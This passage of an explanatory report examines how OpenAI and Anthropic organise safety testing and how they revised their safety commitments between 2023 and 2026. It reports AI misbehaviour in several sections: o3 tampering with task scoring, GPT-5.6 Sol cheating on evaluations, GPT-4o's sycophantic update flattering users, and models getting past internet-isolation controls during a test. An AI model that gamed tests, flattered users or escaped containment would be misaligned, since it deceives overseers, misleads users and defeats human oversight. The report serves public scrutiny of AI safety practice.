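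The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which senior staff in existing teams took over the duties, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

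On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Neither says how many people moved. TNW objected that no single team could now see the whole picture. OpenAI in effect answers that Jain can, but she also manages the rest of the company's safety work, whereas Scandinaro managed only Preparedness. "Disbanded" may also overstate how much changed that July, since OpenAI had said more than a year earlier that the work was spread across several teams.

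Someone at OpenAI was still doing the safety teams' job of assessing catastrophic risks, and reported an inconvenient result. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Readers can't tell from the announcement how much disagreement came before it, or whether a separate team would have reached the same conclusion sooner.

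### Separate or embedded safety staff

About two weeks before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman gave much the same reason for the later changes, promising "deeper integration" of safety with model development.

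There is a good case for having safety researchers work with the people training a model. A safety researcher in that position may notice in the second week that the training rewards the model for hiding mistakes, and get the training changed that afternoon. A separate team might receive the model two months later, when fixing the problem means repeating much of the work. After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, several safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude.

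But if the researcher concludes that the model needs another two months of work, they have to tell a manager whose success depends on launching it and who may also decide their pay and promotion. A researcher who reports to someone else has less to lose by defending an unwelcome result.

A separate team does not automatically have this protection. Superalignment had its own name, leaders and public mission, but research executives still controlled its chips. It was not very independent, so its failure is weak evidence against independent safety teams. A group that can't set its own budget, take a dispute to the board or publish its findings may have no more power than staff inside a product team, and its warnings are easier to ignore.

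Whether safety staff should have a separate team probably depends on their work. Researchers trying to make models safer benefit from being close to the people who train them, but those judging whether a finished model is safe enough to release need more distance, so that they aren't evaluating their own work. By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to fold Superalignment into its wider research was easier to defend than a decision to split up Preparedness would be.

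OpenAI could test this with its own records. If integration works as Chen hopes, safety staff should be finding faults earlier in training, and engineers should be fixing more of them before the final tests. If integration has weakened the safety staff, they should be recommending fewer launch delays, risk reports should be changing more between draft and final versions, and outsiders should be finding serious faults more often after release. Counting objections would not be enough. If safety staff objected to ten launches in the year before the merger and two in the year after, they might have fixed problems earlier, or they might have stopped objecting to them. The number of faults outsiders found after release would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI could also ask an outside group to plant known faults in a test model, then record how long safety staff took to find them and whether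 the warning reached senior managers intact.

TNW proposes a simpler test: whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers the problem first. One such event would be weak evidence, because a company with either structure could catch one dangerous model and miss another.

OpenAI has since begun to try something between the two. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can see more than ordinary outsiders and don't depend on an OpenAI manager for promotion. But they depend on OpenAI for access, so it matters what happens when they want to publish something the company dislikes.

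### How a deadline shapes safety research

Closeness to model development also affects which safety problems researchers study. OpenAI's four-year deadline had already narrowed the choice in 2023. A mathematical theory of alignment might take ten years, so the team had reason to pass over it even if it was promising. Automating the research offered a way to do more in the time available, but it made the team depend on powerful models and large amounts of compute, which product teams wanted most. Unlike a group of theorists, the Superalignment team could not have carried on with its plan after several refused requests for chips.

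The quarterly budget may have added to the pressure. Researchers whose project needs a year to produce anything go through several budget reviews with little to show, while a graph produced in six weeks can help them justify their next allocation. None of Kahn's sources said that researchers chose projects for quick results, but that is a predictable effect of such a system.

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI cited improving measures of progress and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models as reasons for optimism. For example, researchers can have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves, and score the results immediately. But in 2023 the stronger model was not smarter than the researchers overall, and a method that works on it may fail on one that is. A team under pressure to show progress could keep improving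 the score without learning whether the method works on an AI smarter than people.

Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike suggested a further move in this direction, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. One advantage of testing is that an experiment can prove a researcher wrong within days. Goldman also points out that researchers who were mainly worried about future AI had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models, so the two kinds of work overlap. They overlapped further in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during a test, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts. The following month, OpenAI moved staff and compute to alignment in response to behaviour it had already seen, whereas Superalignment had been meant to work on such problems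 in advance.

A person quoted in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a February 2026 article, said that research with no obvious use in the next product had also become harder to pursue. The person said OpenAI now treated language models as an engineering problem, and that work outside the central teams was "increasingly political". Chen rejected the criticism, according to the article. The source was talking about research in general, but long-term safety work would face the same difficulty unless someone senior protected it.

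OpenAI did set one standard in 2023 that was harder to meet with a good score. In a footnote to the announcement, it said that solving the problem included convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had been solved. Brundage later complained of limits on publishing, and Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, with communications and lobbying staff gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish. If they were right, OpenAI was making its own standard harder to meet, because outside researchers would need to read the work to be convinced by it.

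## Testing time and user ratings in OpenAI's launches of 2024 and 2025

Safety staff in any department can affect a launch only if they have time to test the model and executives act on what they find. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks, and closed its Superalignment team the same month. A year later, it released an update to GPT-4o because users who tried it had liked it, although some of its expert testers had doubts. It withdrew the update within days.

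### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the framework's safety tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. One of the newspaper's three anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

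A member of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed so that it could start as soon as it had the model, and had booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati and other executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

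Both sides agree that the team did the tests in a week under strain. The party invitations are weak evidence that executives would have ignored a failure, because staff expected the model to pass. The fallback plan made it easier to act on a bad result, since the company could still have kept its launch date. But someone had to recognise the bad result in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

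*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that outside red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) had also been testing unfinished versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before the launch.

### Days for o3

In April 2025 eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times that they had recently been given "just days" to test new models, according to TechBriefly (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. Windows Central reports that, according to one source, testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 after two months of testing. The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Someone testing o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month, called the change "reckless".

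OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published documents allow a partial check. All but the last row of the table come from miclchen's list, which an AI model researched and miclchen spot-checked. The last row comes from the tester's own report. METR is a nonprofit that measures what models can do without human help, and SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

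| Model | Released | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
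| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some give the period of access and others the time spent working. Still, they suggest that the big drop in testing time came before o3, and that METR's testing time then increased until the summer of 2025. "Just days" describes o1-preview and GPT-4.5 better than METR's work on o3, although other people testing o3 may have had less time than METR. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. None of METR's or SecureBio's testing periods in the table was that long, though METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

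Heidecke's defence is reasonable for dangers that testers already know about. A computer can ask each new model the same 10,000 questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may well have covered more than a month did in 2023. Six months may also have been unusually long because OpenAI was still working out how to test such a model. Automation helps much less with dangers nobody has written a test for, and testers are most likely to find those late.

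### What a short window rules out

To find out everything a model can do, testers may need to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of specialised examples. If a model gives poor answers about growing a virus, for example, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but need further training to apply it. Someone who obtained the model could do that training, so a test without fine-tuning can make the model look safer than it is. Fine-tuning takes time, compute, a custom dataset and outside experts.

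OpenAI had committed to specialised tests that involve fine-tuning its models, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier in 2025, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI told the newspaper that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and disclosed its methods.

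A short testing period also makes it harder to test the version that people will use. Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so testers start on a checkpoint, a copy saved during training. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on checkpoints, while OpenAI said they were almost identical to the final models. OpenAI disclosed in its o3-mini system card that it had done its red-teaming and two persuasion tests on a near-final checkpoint, and all other tests on the final model. The two versions differed only by small improvements from late training. It is hard to know in advance whether such a difference matters. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal with late training alone.

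A few weeks of testing can still reveal a serious fault. OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 that METR had caught the model cheating in about 1 per cent of its attempts at tasks. In one task, where the goal was to make a program run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR tested earlier checkpoints, and cautioned that testing capabilities before release is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

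### How ratings changed GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users instead of telling them the truth. The new version also fuelled users' anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week after the release, OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

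OpenAI makes these updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. In this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each candidate change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

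An invented example shows how two harmless-looking changes can combine in this way. A user says he is about to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. An honest answer explains the risk, and a flattering one praises his courage. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. Memory then lets the model make its praise more personal, which raises the flattering answer's score on the main signal to 0.65.

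| Change | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs count for 30 per cent of the score | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Memory makes the flattery more personal | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Training favours flattery over honesty only when both changes are made. Because training repeats the comparison over a huge number of answers, even a lead of 0.02 can shift the model's behaviour. OpenAI has not published its real weights. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

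### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The results of its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, were generally good. These evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but a model can write good code and still flatter people. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users seeking help to do harm, whereas a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions.

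The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs up and down, so it was checking the model with the same kind of rating it had just trained the model to earn. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and a larger test would have had the same flaw while making the result look more certain. Averages can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If one user in a thousand is in a fragile state and the model encourages a delusion, a test on 10,000 people will include about ten such users, and some of them may press thumbs up.

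Only the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each model before its launch, gave a useful warning. Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Executives therefore had to weigh good numbers against the testers' impressions. They released the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

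OpenAI watched the new version over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The post-mortem is strong evidence for most of this, because OpenAI admits to an embarrassing decision in some detail. But The New York Times later published a different account of what the testers said. Its investigation, carried by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy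 during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but didn't use the word in its formal feedback. If the team raised it formally, OpenAI's executives had a more specific warning than the company admitted.

Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but that the missing test is "only part of the story". He questions whether OpenAI's fix worked and fears that the industry may not be able to prevent this kind of misbehaviour.

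### Targets for daily use

Four employees told The New York Times that users who tried HH were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's post-mortem did not mention this, though it listed "usage patterns" among the results the company looks at in A/B tests. People may come back because they find a chatbot useful or because they have become dependent on it, and the return rate does not separate the two.

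In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff in writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year, according to an investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities that month.

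This is good evidence that OpenAI had a growth target and that its managers saw the safer model's popularity as a problem. It doesn't show that anyone told staff to make the model flattering again. OpenAI could have reached 5 per cent with faster answers or better search, and a cold chatbot may simply be a worse product. Users were certainly attached to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of them revolted and started building their own versions when OpenAI prepared to shut the model down for good on 13 February 2026. The A/B tests had correctly shown that people liked the model, but they could not show whether it was good for them.

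On 1 December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red". The Associated Press, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalised. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked staff to put off other work for this, including AI agents and advertising. By delaying advertising, he put the quality of the product ahead of some revenue.

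OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She is probably right, since ten days is very little time to develop a model, but a memo like this could still affect when a company releases one. The memo is evidence of pressure on product teams, but it does not establish that OpenAI shortened any safety test.

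### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, suing OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

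OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, which it called a tragedy. In its answer to the court that November, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). This doesn't rule out the family's claim, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the rest of a conversation. Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed to his death.

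The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a judge ordered the courts to handle it together with a dozen similar cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). If the cases continue, OpenAI may have to hand over internal records of how it tested ChatGPT and which usage targets it set. These would be better evidence than the anonymous accounts available so far.

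### Launch checks and testing time in 2026

After the sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. Until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to try some models on volunteers first, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

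Some of OpenAI's later conduct fits these promises. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for emotional reliance among users under 18, and for conversations in which the risk of self-harm becomes clear only over several messages. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). In early 2025, a poor result for honesty alone would probably not have blocked a launch.

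Testing time has improved less clearly. In July 2026, some outside testers across the industry said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given outside testers short windows. The British government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, according to miclchen, and another tester, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

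A longer testing window gave SecureBio time to check a repair to GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone evade that screening. SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for such help, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The model then refused every request, even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). A one-week window would have given it time to report the fault but not to check the repair.

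More testing time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, along with a copy without safeguards that let it see past the model's refusals. The Financial Times' sources had described both kinds of access as missing or at risk in 2025. METR tried to estimate how long a software task, measured in human working hours, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated so often that the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. It was about 11 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

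Outside testers also depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Testers may therefore hesitate to complain about being given little time to test.

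Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that testing should start during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it. OpenAI took a step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra by introducing alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use.

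## Anthropic's promise to pause and its revision

A bad test result stops a launch only if the developer is willing to stop. In September 2023 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded two years earlier, promised in writing not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards were good enough. The promise applied whatever other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew it and gave competition as the reason.

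### The policy of 2023

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed capability thresholds, each describing something dangerous that a future model might be able to do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Each threshold came with a required set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated the promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

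A promise like this gives safety staff some leverage. Suppose a new model is nearly ready, but the security work the policy requires still needs six engineers for two months. If the launch has to wait for that work, product managers have a reason to lend the engineers. Otherwise, the security team has to persuade them. Most of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed were in that position.

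Anthropic revised the details three times before 2026 and gave its reasons in a changelog. In October 2024 it lengthened one of the intervals for running a full round of evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. In May 2025 it decided that the security standard for its third level need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That may be right, but the change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4, so outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the deadline had influenced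 the decision.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the more demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

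| Subject | Up to 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready at a threshold | Pause development and deployment | Delay only in two defined situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| Standard for future models | Required safeguards for each safety level | A strong argument that the risk is contained, with no fixed list of controls |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | The third safety level | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
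| Plans for better safeguards | Conditions for carrying on | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reports | On capabilities and safeguards | On overall risk, every three to six months, covering all released models |
| Outside review | Expert input | Public review, compulsory if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions |
| Internal oversight | A Responsible Scaling Officer and a way to report breaches | Both remain |

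Anthropic considers the pressure to finish safety work on time one of the old policy's successes and hopes the roadmap will preserve it. The company will publicly grade its own progress and try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. But a late safeguard, which could delay a model under the old policy, may now result only in a poor grade. Anthropic also has a reason to choose easy goals, because it sets them and grades the results itself.

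### The argument about rivals

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

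Gan's race model gives this argument some support, because in it one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. But the argument works only if rivals would quickly take the place of a company that slowed down, and any company can make it. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, all three carry on, and each can cite the other two as its reason. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026 without waiting for Anthropic.

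Anthropic still promises to delay in only two narrow situations. Both require that it has built a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make the argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. But if one competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards, Anthropic has promised no delay. Race models predict the least caution in roughly this situation, so an unconditional promise would have mattered most here.

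If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals create similar risks anyway, while it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must discuss those rivals' models and safeguards in its risk report. When this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

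OpenAI had added a clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework ten months earlier, in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival.

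OpenAI's requirements therefore stay in force until a competitor acts, whereas Anthropic gave up its general promise in advance. The weakness of OpenAI's clause is that one careless competitor can trigger it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 40 per cent. OpenAI could drop to 60 per cent and still be more protective than its rival, although its condition about overall risk might rule that out. If several developers had such clauses, one company could cite another's reduction to justify its own.

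### Objections to the revision

Tech Trenches' blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts that Anthropic's reasoning was sound and that nobody had to lie, but objects that the company still dropped the safest commitment in the industry once it became a disadvantage. It also notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. The timing does not show that investors asked for the change.

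Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, has a broader objection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a developer whose model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, since otherwise the commitment adds nothing to their ordinary judgement. He doesn't regard the policies as worthless, because he also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically stays below the threshold.

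Barkett and colleagues treat a policy change that follows competitors' behaviour rather than new safety information as a sign of deviance becoming normal. Anthropic's change fits that test, since its stated reason was about competitors. However, Anthropic announced its change and argued for it, while NASA's managers came to accept O-ring damage without noticing that their standard had moved. Anthropic's case therefore looks more like a company responding to the incentives in the race models.

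Anthropic had issued four versions of the policy in the 29 months before the rewrite. It then issued five within five months, starting with version 3.0 and ending with the one dated 8 July. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, but it makes it harder for outsiders to know which promise applies.

### Measuring a doubling in speed

One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats this as a danger in its own right because faster progress could bring all other dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare. In February it set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the wording that had replaced this by July. Under that version, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress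 twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, investigated whether this had happened. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

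The main published evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models is Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

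METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

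Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research output. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, treats progress as the product of training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and she raises her estimate for late 2026 to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own gain at about 12 times.

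Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible precaution in a race, and METR was able to disclose that the redactions had happened, but competition still limited what the public could learn about a safety threshold.

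### What the August report left out

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. In the public version of that month's risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also saw, was worded less definitely. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two, thought it more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

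A measurement of 1.97 can't establish whether the true figure is above or below two. If the estimate is typically off by 0.3 in either direction, there is about a 46 per cent chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's wording was defensible as a best guess, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. This was its second criticism of such a report. In May, METR had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

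In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model while the filing is about where the research is heading.

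By relying on expectation, Anthropic could avoid deciding whether it had already crossed the line, as Cotra believed it had. A kinder interpretation is that Anthropic was right to give a warning before evidence from its current models forced it to. The company also had more reason to be exact in the filing than in August, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

The February policy lists work for Anthropic to do once the threshold is met, including ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI development, and under that policy's general promise Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place before carrying on.

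### Sharma and Coxon

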